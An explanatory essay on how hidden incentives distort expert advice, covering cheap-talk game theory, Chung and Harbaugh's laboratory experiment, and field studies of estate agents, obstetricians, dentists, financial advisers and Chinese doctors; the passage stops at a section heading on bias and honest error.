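# Hidden motives in expert advice: why decision makers struggle to verify an expert's incentives

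## What is a hidden motive, and what can a decision maker check?

People who rely on an expert often cannot tell what the expert gains from the option they choose. Suppose a client has narrowed the options to two funds, A and B, and asks a financial adviser which is better. The adviser says A. The client knows that fund companies pay advisers commissions, but not what this adviser would earn on each fund. If the commissions are equal, the answer probably reflects what the adviser knows about the funds, but if A pays twice as much, it may reflect only the commission. The client cannot tell which case applies from the answer alone.

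An expert has a hidden motive when they have a stake in the outcome and the decision maker does not know whether that stake exists, which outcome it favours or how large it is. In *Advisors with hidden motives*, Onuchic (2025) studies an adviser whose buyer does not know what an object is worth or how much the adviser profits from its sale. The decision maker, whom economists call the principal, is the person or body that relies on the expert and bears the consequences. The expert, or agent, is better informed and either advises the principal or, under delegation, makes the choice.

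An aligned expert wants whatever is best for the decision maker. A biased expert gains more from one option than from another, regardless of which suits the decision maker. A third type, the neutral expert, is easy to overlook. Neutral experts earn the same from either option but nothing if the decision maker chooses neither. *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts* (Chung and Harbaugh, 2019) mentions the American retailer Best Buy, which advertised its "non-commissioned sales professionals". Staff without commissions have no reason to push one television over another, though the shop still wants to sell a television.

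The adviser's "A is better" is cheap talk, because the adviser can say it whether or not it is true, and the client cannot prove it true or false at the time. Verifiable evidence is information that an expert can withhold but cannot fake, such as an audited statement of a fund's fees. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007), a survey of models in which an informed party sends signals to an uninformed one, uses a pianist as an example of such evidence. The pianist can prove a certain level of skill by playing, but cannot prove that the skill goes no higher, since the listener may suspect a deliberately bad performance.

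Game theorists analyse cheap talk by looking for an equilibrium, in which each party does the best it can given what the other does, and beliefs fit that behaviour. Every cheap-talk game has at least one equilibrium that Sobel calls babbling, in which the expert's words have no connection with what the expert knows, the client ignores them, and neither can gain by changing course alone. Babbling can occur even when the two want exactly the same thing, so shared interests allow communication but don't guarantee it.

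### Action, information and preferences

A principal may be unable to see what the agent does, knows, or wants. *The Economics of Agency* (Arrow, 1984) distinguishes hidden action from hidden information. The usual hidden action is effort. A patient cannot check whether a physician was as diligent as possible, even from the outcome, because some patients recover after careless treatment and others die after excellent care. Economists also call the problem of hidden action moral hazard, a term from insurance, where people with a fire policy can become less careful with matches.

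With hidden information, the agent has observed something that the principal has not, so the principal may see everything the agent does and still not know whether it was right. For example, a patient can know that the surgeon operated without knowing whether the scan showed that an operation was needed.

In most of Arrow's cases, the principal knows which way the agent is biased. Factories in a planned economy prefer easy targets, so they have reason to understate what they can produce. A planner who knows this can revise the reported figure upward, even without knowing the true capacity. If the factory's motive were hidden, the planner wouldn't know which way to revise it. Game theorists treat preferences as one more piece of private information and include them in the agent's "type". Preferences deserve separate treatment because the principal needs to know them to interpret everything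 else the agent reports.

Suppose the adviser recommends putting 60,000 dollars into shares. If the client knows that this adviser always adds 10,000, because the commission grows with the sum invested, the client can subtract 10,000. But if the adviser is equally likely to understate the figure by 10,000, perhaps because a rival product pays more, subtracting is as likely to double the error as to remove it. *Truth and Deception* (2026) makes the related point that when a market price responds to a sender's reports, the sender's uncertain benefit adds uncertainty to those reports, and this added uncertainty matters more when the price responds more strongly.

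Hidden motives also make the problem of hidden action worse. To encourage careful research, a client could promise the adviser a bonus of 100 dollars if the recommended fund does well. That may be enough if the adviser secretly earns a commission of 50 dollars on an inferior fund, but it is too small if the commission is 500 dollars, and the client cannot tell which case applies.

Even verifiable evidence is less informative when an adviser's motive is hidden. When every seller wants the buyer to think highly of the product, the seller with the best test report will show it. The seller with the next best report then shows it too, to avoid being grouped with the rest, and so on until the buyer can infer that a seller who shows no report has the worst product. Sobel's version of this result assumes that all sellers want the buyer's response to be as high as possible. If some advisers earn more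 on product A and others on product B, a client who receives no report on A cannot tell whether the adviser is withholding good or bad news about it.

Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, a study of retail financial advice, considers an exception in which the adviser is equally likely to lean up or down by the same amount. The two possibilities cancel, so the client does best to take most figures at face value, and the adviser has no reason to exaggerate. By Ottaviani's formulas, the client is better off than with an adviser known to lean upward. But this requires an exact balance, which few clients can assume. The client choosing between A and B is usually worried about one particular product that somebody might be paying the adviser to sell.

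### How much suspicion should a recommendation carry?

Suppose funds A and B are equally likely to be the better one. A share q of advisers are biased and always say "A". The rest are aligned and tell the truth. The client knows q, perhaps from press coverage, but doesn't know whether their own adviser is biased.

Suppose there are 100 clients, half with aligned advisers and half with advisers biased toward fund A. Fund A is better for 50 clients, and all of them hear "A" because both kinds of adviser recommend it. Fund B is better for the other 50, but only the 25 with aligned advisers hear "B", while the 25 with biased advisers hear "A". So 75 clients hear "A", and it is good advice for 50 of them, or two thirds. The 25 who hear "B" can fully trust it, because no adviser in this example has a reason to recommend B falsely.

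For any q, Bayes' rule (the rule for revising a probability in the light of new information) gives

chance that A is better after hearing "A" = (1/2) / (1/2 + q/2) = 1/(1 + q).

Chung and Harbaugh get the same two-thirds figure in a model where half of the salespeople may be biased. The other salespeople in their model are neutral, though, and may stop telling the truth once customers become suspicious of "A".

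Whether two thirds is good enough depends on the alternative. If a good choice is worth 1, a bad one 0, and leaving the money in a savings account 0.7, the client should follow "A" only if 1/(1 + q) is at least 0.7, so q can be at most 3/7, or about 0.43. If half the advisers are biased, a client who hears "A" should leave the money in savings, even though A is still twice as likely as B to be the better fund. Aligned and biased advisers both lose their influence, and some clients miss a fund that would have suited them.

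The table compares the client's average payoff when the adviser's motive stays hidden with the average payoff when the client learns, before deciding, which kind of adviser is speaking. The figures assume that biased advisers always say "A".

| Share of biased advisers (q) | Chance that A is better after "A" | Average payoff, motive hidden | Average payoff, motive known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
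| 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.950 | 0.970 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.875 | 0.925 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.775 | 0.850 |
| 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.738 | 0.775 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.700 | 0.700 |

Learning an adviser's motive is worth nothing when all advisers are of one kind, because the client already knows the motive. It is worth most near the threshold of 0.43, where the client is nearly indifferent between following "A" and walking away. Even there, the gain is less than a tenth of the value of a good choice.

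Below the threshold, this pattern of behaviour is an equilibrium. The client follows a recommendation of A because it is right often enough, the biased adviser recommends A because it pays the larger commission, and the aligned adviser has no reason to lie. Above the threshold, the pattern is an equilibrium only if biased advisers earn nothing on B. If they earned even a little on B, they would notice that clients leave when told "A" and would recommend B instead, so clients could no longer fully believe a recommendation of B.

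### Checking the motive, the advice or the result

Verification means spending time or money to find out whether something is as stated, and monitoring means doing so repeatedly. The client could verify the adviser's motive, the advice itself or the result of following it, but verifying one reveals little about the others. An adviser may be right about A despite earning a large commission, or wrong despite having no stake in either fund.

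A home buyer can check a mortgage broker's motive by asking what each lender pays. But there are many ways to reward an expert, and a client has to think of all of them. Besides commissions, Ottaviani points to long-term relationships between advisers and product providers, with preferential treatment for advisers who sell more. Under one British rule book that Ottaviani summarises, providers could give advisers research, specialised software with the hardware to run it, and dedicated telephone lines, but not office equipment or employees' salaries. A client who had established that the adviser received no commission would still not know about these other benefits. A client who does discover that the adviser is biased learns to disregard "A", but still doesn't know which fund to buy.

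Checking the advice means testing the claim itself, regardless of who made it or why. A driver whose garage reports worn brake pads can ask to see them. When half the advisers are biased, an infallible test of which fund is better would raise the client's average payoff from 0.775 to 1, three times the gain from learning the adviser's motive. But clients consult experts because they cannot run such tests. Arrow describes the physician's superior knowledge as the basis of the relationship with the patient, and that same superiority prevents the patient from checking the physician's diligence. Partial checks can also mislead, because everything the adviser says about fund A's low fees and good record may be true while fund B, which the adviser never mentions, is better.

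The investor can check the result by looking at the balance after five years, but by then the check can only help with the next decision. Chance also affects the balance, and the investor who bought A did not experience the alternative. With some services, known as credence goods, the client cannot judge the quality even afterwards. For example, a car owner may not know whether a part needed replacing, even after the mechanic has replaced it.

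Results are a poor guide to motives. Suppose the client followed the advice "A" and later learns for certain that A was the better fund. Aligned and biased advisers would both have said "A", so the chance that this adviser is biased is still q. A bad result would prove bias in this example, because aligned advisers here never err. But real experts make honest mistakes, so a client who treats every bad result as proof of a bad motive will dismiss some honest experts.

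Contracts could in principle make up for some of this by tying the expert's pay to what the client can observe. Arrow was struck by how seldom this happens in medicine, where physicians' fees did not depend on the outcome. He explained this partly by the work that complicated contracts require. Somebody has to write them, both parties have to understand them, and somebody has to verify which terms apply in a given case.

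Economists studied simpler problems before they studied uncertain motives. Ross (1973) described the general agency problem, in which an agent chooses an act whose payoff is partly random, and Holmstrom (1979) examined contracts for an agent whose action the principal observes imperfectly. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled advice from an expert whose bias the decision maker knows. Sobel made the motives uncertain in *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), where a person must decide whether to trust another and can learn about the other's reliability only from what the other does. Ottaviani credits John Morgan and Phillip Stocken with the first analysis, in 2000, of an unknown bias in a standard version of the Crawford and Sobel model. Later work studied uncertain motives in new settings. Chung and Harbaugh modelled customers who can leave the shop without buying, and Onuchic modelled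 advisers who disclose evidence instead of merely talking. In *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026), several experts address the same decision maker, and one extension makes the direction of each expert's bias private.

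## How much can advice convey when the expert's motive is unknown?

A client who knows the direction and size of an adviser's bias can still learn something from the advice. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much the client can learn, and their result is the benchmark for the harder case in which the client doesn't know the bias.

### When the client knows the bias

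Suppose a client would do best to hold a fraction t of their savings in shares. The adviser knows t, but the client knows only that it is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The client chooses a fraction y and suffers a loss of (y − t)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The adviser's loss is (y − t − b)², where b is the adviser's bias. If b = 0.1 and the client should hold 50 percent in shares, the adviser would like the client to hold 60 percent.

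This adviser can't credibly report exact figures. If the client believed them, the adviser would say 60 percent when the truth was 50, and if the client then began subtracting 10 points, the adviser would say 70. Subtracting a known bias works only if the adviser adds the same amount however the client responds. A lecturer on MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of a presidential adviser who favours military intervention and tells the president that the conflict is really serious, without admitting to the preference.

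Vaguer advice can be credible. Suppose the adviser says only "low" when t is below some cut c, and "high" when it is above. A client who hears "low" does best to choose the middle of the lower range, c/2, and one who hears "high" chooses the middle of the upper range, (1 + c)/2. An adviser who finds t exactly at the cut must be indifferent between the two words, since otherwise advisers just to one side of it would switch. The adviser's ideal at that point, c + b, must therefore lie halfway between the client's two responses:

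c + b = ½ [c/2 + (1 + c)/2], which gives c = 1/2 − 2b.

With b = 0.1, the cut between "low" and "high" is at 0.3, and the client invests 15 percent after "low" and 65 percent after "high". An adviser who knows that the right figure is 25 percent would like the client to invest 35 percent. Saying "high" would overshoot that by 30 points, while saying "low" falls short by only 20. The adviser therefore truthfully says "low", because the gap between the client's two responses is too large for exaggeration to help.

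As the adviser's bias b grows, the cutoff for saying "high" falls, so the adviser says "high" more often and it conveys less information. At b = 1/4 the cutoff reaches 0, and the adviser says "high" whatever the truth is.

The expert can convey finer grades when the bias is small. Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium the expert in effect reports only which of several intervals contains t. Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides, derives the intervals for a version in which the decision maker has the bias. In the version used here, each interval must be 4b longer than the one below it. If the shortest has length L, then N intervals fill the range when NL + 2bN(N − 1) = 1, so they fit only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. Three grades need a bias below 1/12 and two need a bias below 1/4, so no equilibrium conveys anything once b reaches 1/4. Dean adds that the words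 are arbitrary, so the expert could use the names of football teams.

The table gives the most informative equilibrium for several sizes of bias. The typical error is the square root of the client's average squared loss.

| Bias b | Grades the adviser can use | Client's typical error | Reduction in average squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 6 points | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 13 points | 81% |
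| 0.10 | 2 | 18 points | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 25 points | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 29 points | 0% |

A bias of one percentage point leaves the client with a typical error of six points. The client's choices are right on average, so the client isn't being fooled. The error comes from the vagueness that the adviser needs in order to be credible. This vagueness hurts the adviser too, whose average loss equals the client's plus b². Before the adviser learns t, both would therefore prefer the equilibrium with the most grades, and both would be better off still if the adviser could promise not to exaggerate.

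These losses are specific to a simple setting in which a client who learned t would know exactly what to do. In *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments*, Aybas and Callander (2024) study decisions with many possible actions and much uncertainty. They find an efficient equilibrium, but its outcome is the one the expert would have chosen with full authority.

### Stock analysts who might be biased

Investors often can't tell whether a stock analyst wants to inform them or to push up the price of a company that does business with the analyst's bank. Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, found that any such uncertainty prevents analysts from revealing everything they know. Under certain conditions, an analyst whose interests match the investor's can credibly report bad news, but never good news.

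A simple example shows where the asymmetry comes from. A company's value t is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and investors pay what they expect it to be worth. A share q of analysts want the highest possible price, whatever the value. The rest want the price to equal the value. If investors knew that an analyst always wanted the highest price, they would learn nothing from the report. Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024) lists a sender who always wants the same action among the cases where cheap talk must fail.

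When investors can't tell the analysts apart, the price-pushers all send the most favourable report, "buy". An analyst who reports a low value is therefore credible, because nobody who wanted a high price would send such a report. But an aligned analyst with good news has to use the same word as the price-pushers, and investors who hear "buy" pay only the average value of all the companies that receive it, some of them poor. Call that price x. Aligned analysts report any value below x exactly. For values above x they say "buy", because no other report would bring the price closer to the truth. The price must then satisfy

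x = [q/2 + (1 − q)(1 − x²)/2] / [q + (1 − q)(1 − x)], which gives x = 1/(1 + √q).

If a quarter of analysts are price-pushers, x is 2/3, and a company worth 0.9 sells for 0.67 even when its analyst is honest. If only one analyst in a hundred is a price-pusher, x is 0.91, so honest analysts still can't convey differences among the top 9 percent of companies. The loss at the top depends on the square root of q, so the first few dishonest analysts add the most to it.

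With a quarter of analysts biased, the reports remove 56 percent of investors' average squared error. They would remove 75 percent if investors knew which analysts to ignore. Hiding the motive makes the reports less informative in this example, but investors still learn a good deal, mostly from unfavourable reports.

Morgan and Stocken also offer an explanation for why brokerages use coarse ratings. In the equilibria of their model, as in those of Crawford and Sobel's, advice falls into categories even though the analyst could give a precise figure.

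Blanes i Vidal (2003) looked for the same asymmetry in a large database of earnings forecasts. In his model, investors react more strongly to bad news than to good news, and the gap widens as they become more suspicious of the analyst. The data supported both predictions. The second result is more informative, because investors might react more to bad news for reasons unrelated to the analyst's motives.

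### Why a neutral expert avoids the suspect recommendation

Aligned analysts keep bad news credible because they want the price to be right. By contrast, a salesperson with no commission on any particular product wants to sell the customer something, whichever product it is. Chung and Harbaugh worked out what such neutral experts do when customers suspect them of bias.

In their game, one of two products, A and B, is worth 1 to the customer and the other is worth 0. Each is equally likely to be the valuable one, and only the salesperson knows which it is. The customer can also walk away and take an alternative worth anything from 0 to 1, but the salesperson doesn't know its exact value. The salesperson earns a commission on either product and nothing if the customer walks away. A customer who thinks a recommendation has an 80 percent chance of being right will follow it whenever the alternative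 is worth less than 0.8, which happens 80 percent of the time. The chance of a sale therefore equals the credibility of the recommendation.

Without advice, customers would value products A and B at 0.5 each and buy half the time. If customers know that the salesperson earns the same on both, an honest recommendation raises the chance of a sale to 100 percent. The advice is believable because praising A means criticizing B, so the salesperson can't make both look good.

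Suppose instead that customers know the salesperson's commission is 6 dollars on A and 5 on B. If they trusted both recommendations equally, the salesperson would always say "A". In equilibrium, the salesperson falsely recommends A in a fraction λ of the cases where B is better, which lowers the credibility of "A" to 1/(1 + λ), while "B" remains fully credible. The two recommendations pay equally well when 6/(1 + λ) = 5, so λ = 0.2 and "A" is right five times in six. If A paid twice as much as B, λ would reach 1 and the salesperson would recommend A to everyone.

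Equal commissions do not guarantee honesty either. If the salesperson knows that customers already like A's design, A is easier to sell, so the salesperson can gain by recommending it in some cases where B is better. Economists call this pandering. Customers who expect pandering give less weight to a recommendation of A, which may make A hard to sell even when it is the better product.

Suppose now that half of the salespeople earn more on A, the other half are neutral, and customers can't tell them apart. If the biased ones always say "A" and the neutral ones tell the truth, "A" is right two thirds of the time and "B" is always right, as with the two funds. The honest advisers in the fund example had no reason to change their advice because they were aligned. But neutral salespeople would sell to two thirds of their customers by saying "A" and to all of them by saying "B", so they do better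 to say "B" even when A is the better product.

Suppose neutral salespeople say "B" half the time when A is better. Out of 200 customers, 100 meet a biased salesperson and hear "A", which is right for 50 of them. Another 50 meet a neutral salesperson when B is better, and hear "B". The last 50 meet a neutral salesperson when A is better, so 25 hear "A" and 25 hear "B". In all, 125 customers hear "A", which is right for 75 of them, or 60 percent. The other 75 hear "B", which is right for 50 of them, or 67 percent.

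The lies make "B" less credible, but they also make "A" less credible by removing some of the honest recommendations that supported it. "B" still sells better, so the neutral salespeople recommend it more and more often, until they recommend it to everyone. Each recommendation is then right only half the time. Customers can infer from it which kind of salesperson they have met, but they learn nothing about the products.

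With fewer biased salespeople, the process stops earlier. If their share q is below one half, neutral salespeople falsely recommend B in a fraction q/(1 − q) of the cases where A is better, and each recommendation is right with probability 1 − q. When a quarter of salespeople are biased, each recommendation is therefore right 75 percent of the time. If the rest were aligned instead of neutral, "A" would be right 80 percent of the time and "B" always. When more than half are biased, advice can again convey some information if A's extra commission is small, because biased salespeople then sometimes admit that B is better.

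Chung and Harbaugh call the neutral expert's behaviour political correctness, after a model by Stephen Morris in which advisers protect their reputations by avoiding recommendations that could make them look biased. In Chung and Harbaugh's own game, the expert has no future reputation to protect and only wants to make the current sale.

### The experiment

Chung and Harbaugh tested the game in 2011 on 80 undergraduates at Indiana University, in four sessions of 20. In each session, ten students acted as consultants and ten as clients, interacting anonymously by computer. A good project was worth 10 dollars to the client and a bad one nothing, while the client's own project was worth anything from 0 to 10 dollars. Each treatment lasted ten rounds, and every client was paired with every consultant once. At the end, the computer picked one round from each treatment for payment.

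All sessions went through the same four treatments in the same order. Consultants first earned 8 dollars whether the client chose A or B. They then earned 10 dollars for A and 5 for B, and clients knew this. In the third treatment, hidden bias, half of the consultants had the equal commissions and half the unequal ones, and clients knew only the odds. Finally, all consultants again earned 8 dollars on either project, but a good project B was worth only 5 dollars to the client, which gave consultants a reason to pander. The table covers the last five rounds of each treatment, after the students had time to learn.

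| Treatment | Said "A" when B was better | Said "B" when A was better | Clients accepted "A" | Clients accepted "B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal commissions | 11% | 10% | 81% | 76% |
| Known bias toward A | 41% | 13% | 45% | 77% |
| Hidden bias: biased consultants | 56% | 19% | 52% | 72% |
| Hidden bias: neutral consultants | 13% | 51% | 52% | 72% |
| Clients value A more | 62% | 3% | 58% | 45% |

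(Clients in the hidden-bias treatment couldn't tell the two kinds of consultant apart, so both rows show the same acceptance rates.)

Neutral consultants falsely recommended B in 10 percent of cases when clients knew the commissions on A and B were equal, and in 51 percent when clients suspected a bias toward A. They didn't see the advantage of lying immediately, but they lied for B much more often in the later rounds. Biased consultants also lied more when clients didn't know about their bias, falsely recommending A in 56 percent of cases, up from 41 percent.

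Clients handled the hidden bias less well. Across both kinds of consultant, recommendations of "A" and "B" were each right about two thirds of the time. A client maximizing average earnings would have accepted both at the same rate, about 66 percent. Actual clients accepted "A" too seldom and "B" slightly too often. They seem to have understood that a biased consultant would push A, but not that a neutral one would respond by pushing B. Chung and Harbaugh think this explanation is possible but say they have too little data to be sure.

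Clients who knew of the bias also distrusted the consultants more than they needed to. They accepted "A" 45 percent of the time, but given how often consultants lied, they should have accepted it 68 percent of the time. Revealing a bias can change how both sides behave, so whether it helps overall is a separate question.

Clients still benefited from the advice, earning an average of 27.42 dollars across the four treatments, compared with the 20 dollars they would have earned by ignoring the consultants and always keeping their own project. They would have earned 30.06 dollars by responding optimally to the consultants' actual behaviour, and could have earned 37.50 dollars if all consultants had been honest. Universal honesty would also have raised consultants' earnings from 22.02 to 29.25 dollars, but each consultant could earn more by lying while the others told the truth.

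Chung and Harbaugh ran only four sessions and treated each as a single observation, because students in a session learn from one another. Even when all four sessions agree, their main test can't give a p-value below 1/16, which is above the usual 5 percent threshold. Many of their t-tests pass that threshold, but those assume a normal distribution, which the data don't have. The sessions also differed a good deal. With equal commissions, clients accepted "B" 39 percent of the time in one session and 100 percent in another, perhaps because one consultant in each of the first two sessions kept lying despite having nothing to gain.

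The fixed order of treatments is a problem mainly for the rise from 41 to 56 percent. Every consultant had just spent ten rounds with a higher commission on A, so those who remained biased may have kept doing what they had learned. The neutral consultants had to switch from pushing A to pushing B, so habit can't explain their lies as easily, which makes that result the stronger of the two.

### Reluctance to lie

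If the student consultants had no qualms about lying, their recommendations in the hidden-bias treatment should have been worthless, yet they were right two thirds of the time. Many of the students were reluctant to lie. Of the 40 consultants, 7 lied in at least 80 percent of the cases where it paid, 8 lied in fewer than 20 percent, and the other 25 were in between.

Chung and Harbaugh's theory gives each expert a private cost of lying. When lying is profitable, only experts with a low cost lie, so customers always have some reason to listen. This rules out babbling, as well as odd equilibria in which "A" means B. The theory can't predict exact rates of lying, since nobody knows how reluctant a given group of students will be to lie, but it does predict whether the rates will rise or fall from one treatment to the next, whatever the group's mix of scruples. Consultants who lied 10 percentage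 points more often earned about 40 cents more, because they benefited from the credibility that more scrupulous consultants created at the expense of their own earnings.

Experts may have reasons besides conscience to avoid lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) mentions random audits with penalties and the work of falsifying accounts. It adds to Crawford and Sobel's model a loss for the expert that grows with the size of the lie. In this version, almost every expert exaggerates, and the client, expecting this, marks every claim down. An expert who told the plain truth would be marked down too, leaving the client with too low an estimate. Experts therefore bear the loss from lying even though their exaggerations don't mislead the client on average. Those who know that t is low still reveal it exactly through their inflated claims, but those near the top run out of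 room to exaggerate and end up making the same claims as one another. As the loss from lying grows, experts exaggerate less and communication approaches full honesty.

If claims have no upper limit, even a tiny penalty for lying can make advice almost fully informative. In *Truth and Deception*, the sender faces one penalty for departing from the literal truth and another for leaving the receiver with a false belief. As the lying penalty c approaches zero, the sender exaggerates more and more, by an average amount roughly proportional to 1/c. The receiver can predict this amount and subtract it, so the reports become almost fully informative. But the sender's total penalty, c times the square of the exaggeration, also grows without limit, and a sender who could refuse to report would probably do so. Bertomeu (2026), in *Private Languages*, finds a similar jump for analysts who report against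 valuation models that investors can't see. Without a reporting cost, their reports are cheap talk, but a very small cost can bring them close to full revelation.

When the sender's gain is hidden, the receiver does not know how much exaggeration to subtract from a report. A heavier penalty for lying reduces exaggeration and makes senders differ less in how much they exaggerate. In an extension of *Truth and Deception* where the gain is hidden, heavier penalties can therefore make reports more informative, and both the sender and the receiver may prefer to have them. When the receiver knows the sender's gain, heavier penalties make reports less informative, because senders stick more closely to official wording that describes the facts imperfectly.

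## How are hidden incentives detected, and why can a single client rarely do it?

Chung and Harbaugh set the commissions in their laboratory, so they knew which consultants had a reason to lie. Researchers who study real markets have to infer this from the advice. They need more than a record of what experts recommended, because treatment records often don't show which treatments were necessary, as the American Economic Association notes in a summary of research on childbirth. Researchers therefore look for situations in which the expert's stake changes but the right advice stays the same. If the advice changes with the stake, the stake is the likely cause.

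### Experts acting for themselves

An estate agent who sells a client's house gains little from a higher price. Suppose the commission is 6 percent and the agent keeps a quarter of it. If two more weeks on the market would raise the price by 10,000 dollars, the owner would gain 9,400 dollars and the agent 150. The agent would have to spend those two weeks showing the house, so the agent may be better off telling the owner that the first reasonable offer is a good one. An agent selling their own house has much more reason to wait.

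Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson used this difference in a 2008 study of nearly 100,000 house sales in the suburbs of Chicago. The roughly 3,300 houses that agents owned sold for 3.7 percent more than similar houses owned by clients, and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. On a 300,000-dollar house, 3.7 percent is about 11,000 dollars.

However, agents may own nicer houses, or prepare them better for sale. Levitt and Syverson therefore controlled for 61 words and phrases in the listings. Liu, Nowak and Smith (2018), in *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?*, started from the 2,000 most common words in listings from Atlanta and Phoenix. They used an algorithm to select about 600 in each city that predicted either the price or whether the seller was an agent. Agents' listings were more likely to mention granite, stainless steel appliances and things that were "new". Researchers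 who don't control for such improvements will attribute their value to the agent's patience or bargaining skill.

Before accounting for the listing text, Liu and colleagues found that agents' own houses sold for 3.3 percent more than clients' houses in Atlanta and 4.1 percent more in Phoenix, close to the 3.7 percent found in Chicago. After accounting for the text, the premium fell to 1.7 percent in Phoenix and was no longer statistically significant in Atlanta. If Chicago's agents also repainted before selling, the Chicago figure overestimates what clients lost by selling too soon. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents don't necessarily exploit their clients. But if agents know that a new coat of paint pays for itself and don't tell clients, they are still giving clients worse advice than they give themselves, and listings don't show whether this happens.

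Johnson and Rehavi (2016), in *Physicians Treating Physicians*, compared mothers who were physicians with other highly educated mothers, using birth records from California and Texas, which have almost a quarter of American births. Under the usual payment system, an obstetrician earns several hundred dollars more for a caesarean than for a vaginal delivery, and the operation takes less time on average. The obstetrician has the same financial interest whoever the patient is, but a patient with medical training is harder to persuade.

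Mothers who were physicians were 7 to 9 percent less likely than other mothers to have a caesarean. They and their babies also had fewer health problems, so there was no sign that they refused operations they needed. Differences in which hospitals and doctors the mothers used explained only about a fifth of the gap. The gap came from operations that obstetricians recommended during labour, when a patient can hardly go elsewhere for a second opinion, and not from those planned in advance.

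Physicians might have fewer caesareans than other mothers because they are more reluctant to have surgery. To test for financial motives, Johnson and Rehavi looked at Californian hospitals owned by a health maintenance organisation, an insurer that also provides the care. The organisation paid nearly all its doctors a salary and lost money on each caesarean. Mothers who weren't physicians had fewer caesareans in these hospitals than in hospitals that profited from the operation, while physicians had the same rate in both after adjustment for medical risk. Physicians' attitudes to surgery can't explain why other women's treatment depended on how the hospital earned its money. Mothers weren't assigned to hospitals at random, but if the two kinds of hospital had differed in another important way, the physicians' rates would probably have differed too.

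### Mystery clients

Researchers can make a closer comparison with an audit study, in which trained people pose as clients and visit many experts. The researchers decide what each client needs, owns and says.

In *Health Services as Credence Goods*, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020) sent a test patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists in Switzerland, and 28 percent recommended treatment anyway. Some of these dentists may have misread an X-ray. But dentists with shorter waiting times, who presumably had more empty appointments, were more likely to recommend unnecessary treatment. This suggests a financial motive, though worse dentists may also have fewer patients. The number of competing dentists nearby made no significant difference. In standard visits, dentists overtreated the patient less often when the patient appeared to have a higher social status, so they weren't just targeting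 patients who could afford to pay.

In *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar sent auditors to financial advisers in the Boston area and varied what the auditors said they already owned. Some said they had been chasing returns, which means buying whatever had recently gone up. This mistake earns advisers money because it leads to more trading. Others said they held a lot of company stock, or a diversified portfolio of index funds with very low fees. An adviser earns little from a client who keeps such funds (Washington Monthly, *Think twice about that financial advisor*, 2012). The advisers encouraged clients to chase returns and recommended actively managed funds with higher fees, even to clients whose portfolios needed no change.

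Schoar said in a statement to the US Congress that honest advisers may struggle to compete for poorly informed clients, because less scrupulous advisers can attract them with exaggerated claims. If so, clients can't count on competition to drive out bad advice.

An outsider usually can't tell that an investment is unsuitable without knowing how much risk the client is willing to take. Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017), in *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, avoided this problem by studying life insurance in India, where some policies are strictly dominated, meaning that another available choice would leave the customer better off whatever happens, so no attitude to risk could justify buying them. Agents nevertheless recommended these policies, which paid them high commissions, in the great majority of visits. According to Cafemutual's *Competition, commission disclosure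 improve quality of advice* (2013), a trade-press report on an earlier version of the study, only 9 percent of agents gave suitable advice.

The Indian agents also went along with what uninformed customers already believed, even when it was wrong. If a customer tests an agent by mentioning a product they have heard is good, the agent may agree only to make the sale.

None of these studies changed the expert's own incentive. Lu (2014), in *Insurance coverage and agency problems in doctor prescriptions*, did so in Chinese hospitals. Public hospitals there long sold drugs at a 15 percent markup, which, according to *The VIP Effect in Medicine* (2026), helped to fund doctors' pay. Lu arranged hospital visits in which chance determined whether the patient had insurance and whether the doctor could expect a share of what the patient spent on drugs. (A doctor gains nothing, for example, from a patient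 who plans to buy the drugs elsewhere.)

When doctors expected a share of the money, their prescriptions for insured patients cost 43 percent more than those for uninsured patients. This difference alone doesn't prove self-interest, because a considerate doctor might also choose better, more expensive drugs for a patient whose insurer is paying. Lu therefore compared visits with and without the incentive, since a considerate doctor would favor those drugs in both cases but a self-interested doctor would do so only when expecting a share. Lu concluded that self-interest explained most of the difference.

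### What a single client lacks

A patient who receives an expensive prescription can't see what the same doctor would have prescribed if the doctor earned nothing from the sale. The patient could copy part of Lu's experiment by saying at the start that they will buy the drugs elsewhere. That may lead to a cheaper prescription, but it won't show whether this doctor would otherwise have prescribed too much, because the patient still sees only one of the two prescriptions.

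Research on a profession doesn't settle an individual case either. Suppose that 30 of every 100 dental patients need a filling and that dentists always tell them so, but also recommend fillings to 28 percent of the other 70, the rate found with the Swiss test patient. About 50 patients will be told they need a filling, and 20 of them won't need one. A patient who knows these rates can work out that a recommendation to get a filling has a 40 percent chance of being wrong, but not whether their own dentist recommends unnecessary fillings.

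A client would have to repeat the comparison many times to detect a hidden incentive. Suppose a homeowner suspects that an estate agent sells clients' houses for 3.7 percent too little. Even similar houses vary in price, so suppose that sale prices typically differ from the expected price by 15 percent. By the usual statistical standards, the owner would need about 130 sales by that agent to have a good chance of detecting the shortfall, even if the owner knew exactly what each house should have fetched. Liu and colleagues mention that home buyers enter the market about once every ten years, and at that rate 130 sales would take 1,300 years.

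Researchers and regulators can detect small biases by combining the experiences of many clients. This reveals more about a profession than about any one of its members, although regulators also keep misconduct records on individual financial advisers. AI advisers are easier to test individually because a tester can ask a model the same question thousands of times with one detail changed.

With credence goods, the client can't learn much from the outcome. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, contrast them with clothes, which buyers can inspect in the shop, and wine, which they can judge once they drink it. A healthy tooth doesn't hurt before an unnecessary filling, and it usually doesn't hurt afterwards, so the patient has no reason to complain. Undertreatment is often easier to notice, because the toothache continues.

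### Bias and honest error

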